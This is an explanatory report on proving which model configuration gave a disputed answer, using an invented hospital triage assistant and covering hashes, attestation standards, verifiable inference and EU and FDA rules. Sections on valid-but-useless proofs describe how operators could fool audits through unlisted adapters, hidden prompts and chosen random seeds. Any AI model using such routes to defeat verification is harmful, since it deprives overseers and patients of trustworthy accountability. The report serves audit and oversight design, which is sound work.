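# Proving the operating state of foundation models in regulated settings

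## Background: how a model is built, served and approved

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on a broad body of data and that many organisations then adapt to their own uses. Hospitals, banks and public bodies use such models for work that needs approval beforehand. An approval applies to a particular model in a particular operating state, which is everything that determines the model's output at a given moment, including its weights, prompts, settings, software and hardware. Proving the operating state means showing, without relying on the operator's word, that a given answer came from the state the approving body examined. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) listed as unsolved the question of how to verify that the model version in use is the one an auditor evaluated. Researchers have since built working methods for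 parts of this problem.

In an invented example, a hospital uses a triage assistant. A nurse types in a patient's complaint and vital signs, and the assistant returns a level on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-step scale on which 1 is the most urgent. The assistant runs on a 70-billion-parameter model and gives 50,000 answers a day. One answer puts a patient with chest pain at level 4, and the patient comes to harm in the waiting room. The family complains three months later, after the assistant has given about 4.5 million more answers. An assessor must decide whether the approved model, in its approved condition, gave the answer in question. This is separate from whether level 4 was medically correct, since approved and unapproved models can both give good or bad answers.

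The hospital could have set up its assistant in either of two ways. In the self-hosted variant, it downloads open weights, which the developer has published, and runs them on its own machines. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes such a setup at University Hospital Bonn, where 22 radiologists took part in a one-week pilot of DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, on a single server with eight graphics processors. Bonn's platform now serves more than 10,000 employees. Hokkaido University Hospital has run an open model with about a trillion parameters on one machine inside its closed network since September 14, 2026, according to *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026).

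In the vendor variant, the hospital sends each request over the internet to a closed model, whose weights never leave the vendor. OpenAI's changelog for November 24, 2026 lists healthcare configurations of this kind, which pair some of its models with both software for clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources.

### From training to an answer

The weights of a neural network are the strengths of the connections between its units, stored as numbers in a file. ("Parameters" means nearly the same thing.) During training, software feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights a little each time. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

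Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on narrower data. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, McKinley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model of only 7 billion parameters on paediatric triage data, and it then made fewer clinically significant errors than commercial models such as GPT-4o. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) reports that fine-tuned open models can match or beat commercial ones at predicting the exact triage level. A hospital therefore has good reason to alter the weights it downloads. But each round of fine-tuning produces a different file, often with nearly the same name, and approval of the old file may not cover the new one.

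Inference means running the trained model on new input. The weights stay fixed, so the same set can produce all 50,000 of a day's answers. Software cuts the nurse's note into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through the network layer by layer. Each layer computes numbers called activations, which differ from note to note. The network then produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

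The picking is known as sampling, and it usually involves chance. The software first turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities, using a setting $T$, the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at temperature 1 the disputed note gives level 3 a probability of 60% and level 4 a probability of 40%. At temperature 0.5 the same scores give 69% and 31%, and at temperature 0 the software always picks level 3. Entering the note twice at temperature 1 will produce two different levels 48% of the time. An assessor who re-enters it and sees level 3 has therefore learned very little about which model gave level 4.

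The system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places before every user's input. Changing a single line of it can affect a model's performance, even when the model's weights stay the same. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a line to its coding product's system prompt that limited the length of answers. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the line four days after adding it, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

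Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 GB. At 4 bits they take up 35 GB, which fits on one 80 GB graphics processor, while the 16-bit version needs at least two. Because 4 bits can represent only 16 values, nearly every weight is rounded slightly, which changes some of the model's answers. The Bonn team had to quantise because, even at 8 bits, its model's 671 billion weights would not have fit in the 640 GB on its eight processors.

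The hardware and software that run a model can also change its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company serves Claude on three types of chip. In December 2024 its engineers found that on one of them, Google's TPU, the software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, because two parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and ranked different tokens highest. The output could therefore be wrong even if the weights, prompt and temperature were all as approved.

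### What an approval attaches to

An operating state becomes a certified state when an authorised body approves it for a stated use. In practice, approvals rarely describe the state in detail. In June 2026, UpDoc announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its software, which UpDoc describes as the first such medical device with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* identifies the product as "UpDoc (01-00-US)", a product number that does not by itself specify a set of weights, and gives its use as medication management for adults with type 2 diabetes.

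The clearance also includes a plan for later changes. Under the FDA's letter to the company, a change consistent with the plan needs no new application, but a major change in the intended use does. One approval can therefore cover several operating states in succession, and an assessor has to find out which one was in use on the day of the disputed answer.

A hospital's internal approvals can be even looser. In Bonn, the board, the data protection officer, the information security officer, the works council and the compliance department all had input. Nowak and colleagues designed the platform so that its security arrangements stay the same when the model changes. This is sensible engineering, but if an approval covers only the platform, the assessor has no certified model to compare the running model with.

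### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Comparing a running model with an approved one requires a way to identify 140 GB of numbers exactly. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The common hash function SHA-256 turns input of any length into 64 characters. These begin 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello", though the two words differ by only one bit in the usual text encoding. The full set of weights also reduces to 64 characters, and nobody has published a way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hospital's file yields the hash in the approval record, it is the approved file. The 4-bit version of the same model has a different hash, even if its answers are similar.

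A digital signature ties a message to whoever holds a secret key. Suppose the approving body writes "triage assistant, weights with hash 2cf24dba…, approved 1 March" and signs it with its secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the hospital changes "March" to "June". A valid signature shows that the approving body signed this exact text, but it doesn't show what a server later loaded.

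A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data, so that its owner cannot swap the data later. It suits a vendor that wants to keep its settings secret. Suppose the secret is "temperature 0.2". Publishing the plain hash of those words would give the secret away, because a rival could hash 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on until one matched. The vendor therefore joins a long random number $r$ to the data $m$ and publishes

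$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and the bars mean that one string follows the other. In a dispute the vendor gives $r$ and $m$ to the assessor, who recomputes the hash and compares it with $c$. A match shows that the vendor had settled on this temperature when it published $c$. Whether its servers used the setting is a further question.

### Who holds the evidence

The hospital is the deployer in both variants, meaning it uses the model on people. The assessor is the verifier, meaning it checks claims about the model. The provider makes or serves the model, and in the vendor variant this is the vendor. In the self-hosted variant, the developer made the model but the hospital serves it. Whoever serves the model holds most of the evidence.

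| Evidence about the disputed answer | Self-hosted variant | Vendor variant |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, their hash and number format | Hospital | Vendor |
| System prompt | Hospital | Hospital for its own text, vendor for anything it adds |
| Sampling settings | Hospital | Hospital for those it sends, vendor for the rest |
| Serving software and hardware | Hospital | Vendor |
| The nurse's note and the answer | Hospital, while it keeps them | Hospital and vendor, while they keep them |
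| Approval record | Hospital and approving body | Hospital or device maker, and approving body |

The family's complaint goes to the hospital, which in the vendor variant has little evidence beyond its own requests, the replies and a contract. An outside assessor is in no better position. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding services, assumes that the provider controls the weights, the sampling, the hidden prompts and the number format, while the auditor observes only what any client receives. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that the auditor also usually arrives late and has no control over internal logging.

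The model name in a vendor's reply does not prove which model produced it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that serves a model with 8 billion parameters under the name of one with 70 billion, whether on purpose or by accident. At 16 bits per parameter, the smaller model needs 16 GB of memory instead of 140 GB, so the provider has a reason to substitute it. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to servers configured for a different purpose, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. At 0.8%, 400 of the triage assistant's requests would go to the wrong servers each day. Anthropic's privacy rules, which limit when engineers may read users' conversations, slowed its search for the cause.

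Vendors also retire closed models. OpenAI moves each of its models from "active" to "deprecated" to "shutdown", after which the standard interface no longer accepts requests. *Clarification needed*, a customer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a notice that several GPT-5 versions dated August 2025 will shut down on December 10, 2026. If one of them had answered the nurse in November, the assessor who took up the case in February could no longer query it. The customer asked whether the undated name "gpt-5-mini" would survive the dated version. This matters to a hospital too, because an undated name can leave the choice of version to the vendor.

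In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it does not intend as guidance. According to Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the maker of the finished device must evaluate it even when another company supplies the model inside. The FDA asks which contracts and technical controls would let device makers detect and respond to the supplier's updates.

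Self-hosting gives the hospital control of every file and log, but its evidence still lacks credibility because the hospital could have altered any of these records since the complaint arrived. It may also have deleted what it needs. Bonn's data protection officer allowed the hospital to keep chats for at most 30 days. Under such a rule, the disputed conversation would have been deleted two months before the assessor asked for it, unless the hospital had put a copy in the patient's record.

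### Two meanings of "internal state"

People who ask for proof of a model's "internal state" may mean the configuration the operator loaded: the weights and their format, the prompt, the settings, and the software and hardware used to run the model. They may also mean what the network computed while it answered, meaning its activations and whatever they represent.

The loaded configuration is far easier to prove, because it consists mostly of files that stay the same from one answer to the next. An approving body can record the files' hashes in advance, and an assessor can later check that the reported hashes match without understanding the model's weights. The hard part is knowing whether to trust the report of what the server had loaded at the time, which is a security engineering problem.

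Activations offer nothing comparable. Llama 3 70B, an open model of the same size as the hospital's, passes 8,192 numbers per token through each of its 80 layers. A note and answer totalling 1,000 tokens would produce about 655 million numbers, or 1.3 GB at 16 bits, so 50,000 answers a day would take up about 65 terabytes. Storage is a smaller problem than interpretation, because someone with the exact configuration and input could in principle recompute the numbers. But no approving body has a list of correct activations for a patient with chest pain, and nobody can yet tell from the numbers, in general and with confidence, why the network produced one level rather than another.

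Aviation engineers met this problem with much smaller networks. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, found that they could not trace the parameters of a network's inner layers to safety requirements, as certifiers do with lines of ordinary code. Their scheme instead keeps a traceable record of the architecture, the weights and the test data, and judges the system by its measured performance. It covers only models that always return the same output for the same input, which excludes language models that use sampling. Tracing parameters to requirements is even harder with 70 billion weights. Proof that the approved configuration was running would therefore settle the assessor's question, but it would not let the assessor explain to the family why the network rated chest pain a 4.

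## What a proof of operating state has to establish

Before asking the hospital for evidence, the assessor has to write down the claim the evidence should support. "The approved model gave this answer" is too vague, because "the model" could mean the weights file, the file plus everything loaded with it, or the product name on the approval. To make the claim precise, the assessor starts by listing everything that could have changed the answer.

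### The state at inference

| Item | What it is | How a change could affect the triage answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file of learned numbers | Another version rates chest pain differently |
| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that the software adds to the main ones | An adapter tuned on children also changes the ratings of adults |
| Number format | The bits used for each weight and each calculation | Rounding tips a close call from 3 to 4 |
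| Tokenizer | The rules that cut text into tokens and number them | The network receives different numbers for the same note |
| Hidden prompts | Instructions that the hospital or vendor adds to the nurse's note | A line warns against rating patients as too urgent |
| Sampling rule and random seed | The temperature and similar settings, and the number that starts the random draws | One seed gives level 3 and another gives level 4 |
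| Routing | The rule that sends each request to one of several models | Short notes go to a smaller model |
| Retrieved documents | Texts that the software looks up and adds to the prompt | The index still holds last year's chest-pain protocol |
| Serving software | The programs and libraries that run the network | An update changes the order of the arithmetic |
| Hardware | The type and number of processors | Another chip rounds differently |
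| Batch size | The number of requests processed together | A busy hour changes the rounding |

The table includes the last three rows because processors round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the total. Cankaya (2026) ran the same models on the same inputs repeatedly in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. The results matched to the last bit when the processor model, software versions, number format, batch size and the way processors shared the work were all fixed. The exceptions were some models with integer weights, whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Number format had the largest effect on the results, and batch size had one of the smallest.

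Two of Cankaya's findings shorten the assessor's list. Different cards of the same processor model gave identical results, so repeating the calculation doesn't require the original card. The number of other requests in the batch affected the results but their content did not, so the hospital can disclose the batch size without handing over other patients' notes.

### The state in training

Training has a separate state, which consists of the data and their order, the code, the optimiser state, the checkpoints and the random seeds. Order matters because each adjustment starts from the weights that the previous one produced. The optimiser is the routine that turns errors into adjustments, and it usually stores information about past adjustments. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two extra numbers for every weight. For a 70-billion-parameter model, these take up 560 GB at 32 bits each. Checkpoints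 are copies of the model that the developer saves during training. The seeds determine the starting weights and how the software shuffles the data.

A developer can delete every record of how a model's weights were produced without changing the finished model's answers, so an assessor who wants to know where the weights came from depends on what the developer chose to keep.

### Proofs that are valid and useless

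Suppose the hospital proves that its weights file has the approved hash but leaves adapters off the list. An adapter changes the calculation without touching the file. Where the approved network uses a matrix $W$, the server uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices from the adapter. If $W$ has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds 67 million numbers. An adapter with 16 columns in $B$ and 16 rows in $A$ adds only 262,144, or 0.4%, which is enough to retrain the model's habits on a narrow task. The hash of $W$ still matches, and the proof is correct in every step, but the answer came from $W'$.

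A hidden prompt can go undetected in a similar way. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft specification from the company Cyntrisec, proposes that a server sign a receipt for every answer. The receipt contains hashes of the model files, the request and the response. But the server's software determines which bytes are hashed as the request, and these may differ from what the model reads. A vendor could hash the nurse's note, then add "avoid levels 1 to 3 unless vital signs are abnormal", and still issue a receipt whose hashes all match. The draft defers separate hashes for the system prompt and retrieved documents to a future version.

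Leaving out the random seed lets the hospital choose it afterwards. Suppose an unapproved model gave level 4. The hospital runs the nurse's note through the approved model, which at temperature 1 gives level 4 with a probability of 40%. It tries different seeds until level 4 appears, which takes 2.5 attempts on average, and presents that run as the original. Anyone who repeats the run with that seed will get level 4. This works because the answer is a single digit. For a page of text, the hospital would have to reproduce the same sequence of hundreds of tokens, which is practically impossible. Fixing the seed before the answer exists, for example by deriving it from the request number, prevents this.

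### The claim and its error bound

Let $c$ be a configuration that covers every item in the inference table, $x$ the nurse's note, $y$ the answer and $t$ the time. Let $C(t)$ be the set of configurations that the approving body had certified at that time. The claim is then

$$c \in C(t) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{running } c \text{ on } x \text{ at time } t \text{ produced } y.$$

$C$ is a set because an approval can allow some variation, such as any batch size up to 64 and any seed chosen by an agreed rule. It depends on $t$ because approvals change, so a configuration approved in March may no longer be approved in June.

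The word "produced" refers to an event. The statement that $c$ gives $y$ when run on $x$ is weaker, because it can be true even if another model gave the nurse her answer. Lim and Yong (2026) make this point in *Seal, Then Sample* about their own system for proving that a language model's calculation was correct. The system works on a copy of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, and a proof about the copy is not evidence that the original ran. The copy also behaves differently from the original. The two ranked the same next token first at about 85% of 334,705 positions tested in a standard text collection. To rely on such proofs, a hospital would have to serve the converted copy, and the approving body would have to certify it.

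No check is perfect, so the assessor also needs a limit on its errors. A check has soundness error $\varepsilon$ if, for every false claim and whatever the prover does,

$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts}] \le \varepsilon.$$

This is not the probability that the hospital is lying. It is the chance that a lie would get through.

A check can have a large $\varepsilon$ even when all its cryptography is sound. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Lim and Yong split the calculation into 163 pieces. The prover commits to the numbers that pass between the pieces, and then has to prove the first and last pieces and three random ones from the other 161. If exactly one of those 161 is false, the check misses it with probability

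$$\frac{\binom{160}{3}}{\binom{161}{3}} = \frac{158}{161} \approx 98\%.$$

Such a check is useful against a provider that cheats all the time, since 160 independent audits of the same fault would have a 95% chance of finding it. But the family's complaint concerns one answer, so the assessor would have to ask for proofs of all the remaining pieces. The system allows this as long as the prover has kept the data.

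### What the evidence must provide

The evidence has to cover the complete state, because the operator is free to change anything the evidence omits. This is harder than hashing one large file. Lim and Yong's software produces hashes of the main weights and of the scaling factors used for rounding. They note that a registry of approved models would also have to fix the remaining parameters, the tokenizer version, the rule for choosing tokens and the version of the proving software.

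The evidence must also tie that state to this note and this answer. Proof that a server ran the approved model all day is of little use if a router sent the request to a different server. AIR's receipts put the model, request and response under one signature, which is the right structure. But the hashes are only as reliable as the software that computed them, and Tsyrulnikov warns that they do not prove that the response is the model's output for that request.

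A proof must also establish when the answer was produced. In a live check, the verifier can send a nonce, a random number that the server must include in its signed reply. An old recording can't contain the new number, so the reply must be fresh. An assessor who arrives three months later can't do this, and a nonce that someone else sent on the day doesn't help an assessor who neither issued nor saw it. AIR's receipts include a time, but the server writes it. For a past answer, an outside party must have dated the record soon after the event, for instance by adding a signed timestamp in a public log. Such a log would still not reveal a receipt that the hospital had never submitted.

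The list of approved configurations, $C$, has to come from a body with the authority to approve them. If the hospital can edit $C$, it can certify any configuration after the complaint. The measurements also must not depend on the honesty of the party being examined. Tsyrulnikov classifies the 18 fields in an AIR receipt by how someone else could confirm them. Twelve rest entirely on what the server software reports, including the model's name, its version and the time of the answer. Four can be compared with something an outsider may hold, such as the original request or an approved hash. The other two are credible only after someone has checked the hardware's attestation.

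The proof must not expose the nurse's note or a vendor's model weights to people who have no right to see them. Someone could guess the triage level from a plain hash as easily as they could guess a temperature setting, so the record needs a cryptographic commitment instead.

Finally, the proof has to be practical to produce and check. On a machine with 2 TB of memory, Lim and Yong needed 1,259 seconds to prove five of the 163 pieces and another 46 seconds to verify them. At that rate, proving five pieces for each of the triage assistant's 50,000 daily answers would keep about 730 machines busy, and verifying them would occupy another 27. Handling several requests in one proof reduces the work, by a factor of 6.5 in their test with 12 requests to a much smaller model. A hospital would still do better to keep a lightweight record of every answer and produce a full proof only when someone disputes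 an answer.

### Five different claims

People who ask for proof that a model was "in its approved state" may have any of five claims in mind:

1. The file on the server is the approved file.
2. This answer came from this configuration.
3. The configuration came from the declared training.
4. Measurements inside the network lay in an approved range.
5. The model is safe for this use.

They tell the hospital progressively more, and each leaves the next one open.

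A server can have the approved file on its disk and still run something else. Even if it loads the approved file, it may convert the weights to 4 bits while loading them into memory. The hash in an AIR receipt identifies the stored files, not the form in which the processor used them.

Knowing the exact configuration behind an answer does not reveal how the developer trained the model. A hash depends only on the bytes in the file. If the developer secretly trained the model on the approving body's test cases, the model would score very well, the body would approve the file, and every later hash check would succeed. An internet draft by Sharif proposes a chain of signatures from the training data through the model version to each output. The signatures would identify who vouched for each link, but could not by themselves rule out training data that the developer had not disclosed. Reuel and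 colleagues list two related open problems in the field: verifying training data and proving that a particular training process produced a particular model, known as proof of learning.

A network's activations depend on its input as well as its weights, so training that went exactly as declared does not determine what happens inside the network on a new note. Suppose the approving body required that a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, output less than a 30% chance that the model was guessing. A model trained as declared could still produce a reading of 70% on a note about a patient with unusual symptoms.

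A probe reading within the range doesn't show that the model is safe. The probe can be wrong, and it covers only a property that somebody thought to measure. Safety in triage also depends on things outside the network, such as whether a nurse can overrule a level 4 rating and how often staff check on people in the waiting room.

The later claims also do not imply the earlier ones, since an unapproved model can be safe. The assessor's formal claim is about the approved configuration and the answer it gave, and proving it would not settle questions about training, internal measurements or safety.

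### The internet standards for attestation

Engineers have faced a general version of this problem for years, because computers on a network often have to check what software another computer is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides a framework for determining whether another system is in an "intended operating state". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 9334 in January 2023. In one of its examples, a healthcare system refuses to send patients' records to a machine until it has confirmed that the machine is in a good state. The document is informational, and it defines roles and terms but does not specify protocols.

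| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server that runs the assistant |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with reference values | The assessor, or a service the assessor trusts |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | Whoever decides the complaint |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably | The maker of the processor |
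| Reference value provider | Supplies the values for comparison | The approving body |

Inside the attester, one component measures another, for example by hashing a program before it starts, and signs the result. Birkholz and colleagues require the two components to be isolated so that a program cannot forge evidence about itself. The verifier may check that a value equals a reference value, belongs to a set of reference values or falls within a range. The assessor's condition $c \in C(t)$ is a set-membership check, and a range check would suit a probe's reading. The framework could therefore cover claims about AI models if someone supplies the measurements and reference values.

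The attester's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence. A value in the evidence can also be much older than its signature. For example, a server might measure its software at startup and sign the result days later. The evidence describes a machine at a certain time, so if an answer is disputed, someone still has to connect that evidence to the nurse's request.

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam et al., 2025) defines a format for the evidence. The IETF published it in April 2025 as RFC 9711, a proposed standard. The token is a signed list of claims about a device. It can include a nonce, the hardware model, a list of software from the software's maker, measurements made on the device, and whether debugging tools are switched off. It can also point to a letter of approval for a certification the device has received. Another field gives the result of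 comparing each measurement with its reference value: success, failure, not run or absent.

None of these claims is mandatory. Lundblade and colleagues also hold that nobody can standardise what to measure across different hardware and software, so the recipient has to ask the measuring system's maker what "success" means. Local policy sets the rules a verifier applies. Two hospitals could therefore present valid tokens reporting success when one had measured the model's weights and the other only the operating system.

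The standard has no claims designed for AI models, as Messous, Morand and Liu (2026) point out in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*. Their draft, which was set to expire on August 27, 2026, would add hashes of the weights and architecture, a name for the training data and a reference to a list of the software used. Tsyrulnikov's AIR receipts would add the link to a single request and response. Both are proposals by individuals, and the IETF has not endorsed them. Even together they have no fields for the random seed, the sampling settings or the batch size. AIR receipts also do not cover the state of the graphics processors on which a large model runs.

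Adding new fields would be easier than settling who decides the reference values. The IETF's attestation group is also working on a common format for these values, according to its list of *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. Under RFC 9334, a manufacturer would typically choose the values, which makes sense for a router or a phone. In the triage case, this could mean that the vendor under examination writes the list of acceptable configurations. Lawmakers and regulators would have to decide whether to give that job to an approving body, and neither RFC addresses that question.

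## What regulators ask providers to show

Regulators in the European Union and the United States ask for product descriptions, test results, plans for later changes and logs. Most of this evidence concerns whether the product is safe for its intended use, and nearly all of it comes from the company being examined. Regulators do not yet require a hospital or a vendor to prove which configuration gave a particular answer.

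### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk uses, and its Annex III lists emergency patient triage among them. Article 12, on logs, takes effect on December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A triage assistant can fall into both categories. Articles 11 and 15, on documentation and accuracy, follow the same postponed timetable, so an assessor with an earlier case cannot rely on any of the three articles.

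Most of these duties fall on the provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. A hospital that builds a triage assistant on open weights would usually be both provider and deployer.

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the versions of relevant software, the hardware on which the system should run, and any pre-trained model from another company. The provider must also describe the training data and where they came from, list planned changes, and attach test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

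Much of this matches the assessor's list of things that can change an answer. But the provider chooses the version name, and Annex IV does not require a hash of the weights. If the hospital fine-tunes its model again in June and forgets to change the version number, the documentation will fit both the old file and the new one. The account of the training data has a similar weakness, because it is the provider's own declaration.

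For most uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, including triage, the provider checks its own compliance, although medical device law may require an outside body to be involved. Without one, the list of approved configurations exists only in the provider's files.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its outputs or performance. This protects the hospital from hackers, but the assessor is worried that someone authorised to change the configuration did so and later denied it.

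Of the EU AI Act's requirements, Article 12 is the most relevant to investigating a disputed answer. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its daily operation. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. An unplanned switch to a different model could well qualify.

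The Act sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. They are the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They do not include the model's version. For triage, the provider decides which events are relevant.

Article 12 also does not require logs to be tamper-evident, meaning that any later edit can be detected. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If a complaint came after three months, the assessor would normally still have a record, but the Act's requirements alone would not ensure that the assessor could tell whether the hospital had rewritten it.

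### Two draft standards for logs

Technical standards could fill in what Article 12 leaves open. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product which follows the standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical basis, and the draft European standard prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act. In June 2026 the international draft was at its last stage before publication, while national standards bodies were still commenting on the European one. The European catalogue gives planned publication dates of May 30, 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and June 14, 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. That would leave providers about six months before the first legal deadline.

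CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, in terms close to the assessor's question. Someone must be able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched "the version placed on the market" and stayed within its intended purpose. If this wording survives, European law will have a recognised standard that treats the identity of the running version as something to verify.

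Meeting the definition still does not prove the system's operating state. The definition refers to a version, which might not cover the random seed, the batch size or a hidden prompt. It also relies on logs that the system generates. If those logs record "version 3.1" because a configuration file listed it, the authority will reconstruct the version listed in the file, which may not be the version that ran.

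Under CEN, the provider's duties depend on the kind of harm that could occur. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify and attribute the harm. Undertreated chest pain can permanently damage the heart, so a triage assistant's logs would probably need to last well beyond Bonn's 30-day limit.

It is less clear whether the logs must be tamper-evident. The general requirements in the November 2025 draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), oblige an organisation to identify its logs' integrity and confidentiality needs and to protect the information. The draft lists checking the data for tampering among the things that logging "can include". Standards use "can" for a possibility and "shall" for a requirement. A hospital could therefore read those general requirements as allowing ordinary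 passwords and access rights, which keep outsiders away from the log but don't stop the hospital's own administrators from altering it.

The European draft bases some of its requirements on the international one and has its own clause on log protection. Both drafts can change before publication, so a hospital that wants tamper-evident logs should specify them in its contracts. The international draft does help the assessor by requiring providers to justify, in their technical documentation, which events the system logs, how accurate its timestamps are, and what limits storage or privacy impose. A provider that left the model's hash out of its logs would at least have to justify its choice of events.

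### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA already lets device makers submit a plan for future changes to their AI, which it reviews along with the device. Its guidance on these predetermined change control plans, reissued in August 2025, calls for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. After the review, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application, as UpDoc can under its clearance.

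Such a plan turns the set of approved configurations from a list into a rule:

$$C = \{\,c : c \text{ results from a planned change and passes the plan's tests}\,\}$$

The rule lets a maker fix a fault in days instead of waiting for the regulator. But the FDA may never have seen the version that answered the nurse, so the assessor has to get the maker's records to find out whether that version passed its tests. The test results support a claim that the version was safe for its use, but they don't show that it was running at the time.

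A plan also works best when the maker controls the model. If a company builds a device on another company's foundation model, the supplier can change the model on its own schedule, and the device maker may learn of the change late or not at all. MedTech Dive reports that most of the more than 1,000 AI devices the FDA has authorised do not use generative AI.

The FDA took up this problem in a discussion paper in August 2026, which contains 26 questions, including one on updates to third-party models. The paper is not guidance, and the FDA says it does not convey even proposed expectations for the evidence in future applications, so it sets no requirements for device makers. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

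According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a range of controls on changes. These run from requiring the maker only to document a change in its quality system to requiring FDA authorisation before the maker puts the change into use. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

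One form of monitoring is re-benchmarking, in which the maker repeats the original tests at intervals. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) describes it as testing against thresholds fixed in advance, alongside clinician reviews of real inputs and outputs and checks for declining performance. Re-benchmarking would show whether the product still performs well enough, but it might not reveal a substituted model, because that model might also perform well enough.

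Specialists disagree about the trade between early and late evidence. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* supports it because makers would save time and money and the FDA would receive more evidence. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful because the FDA has offered this trade in earlier guidance but, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to make it. The monitoring might also require new legal powers.

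The discussion paper's other idea is a voluntary master file for foundation models. The model's developer would give the FDA confidential information. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to that information without seeing it. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this with drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule may tell the FDA how it makes the capsule without telling the drug company. Hall Render's *FDA seeks input on the future of GenAI-enabled medical device oversight* (2026) explains that the file is needed because the foundation model can affect refusals, output formats and version control in the finished device, yet the device maker may have little access to information about the model.

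A master file would be a good place to keep reference values. The developer could register a hash of each version before releasing it, giving the FDA a dated list that the developer could not edit without its knowledge. However, the law firms describe the proposal as involving information such as model cards, and a developer could decline to take part. The list also would not show which version answered the nurse, even if it were complete.

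The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 comments, with widely varied advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports testing on specific clinical tasks and calls for industry and standards bodies to help develop the methods. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools.

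By early November the FDA had not settled on a policy, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). It planned to develop one, but that may take a while. Covington notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later. But the first change control plans appeared in 2020, before Congress authorised them and before any guidance existed. A device maker that wanted to offer hashes or attestations could likewise propose them in its application without waiting for a general rule.

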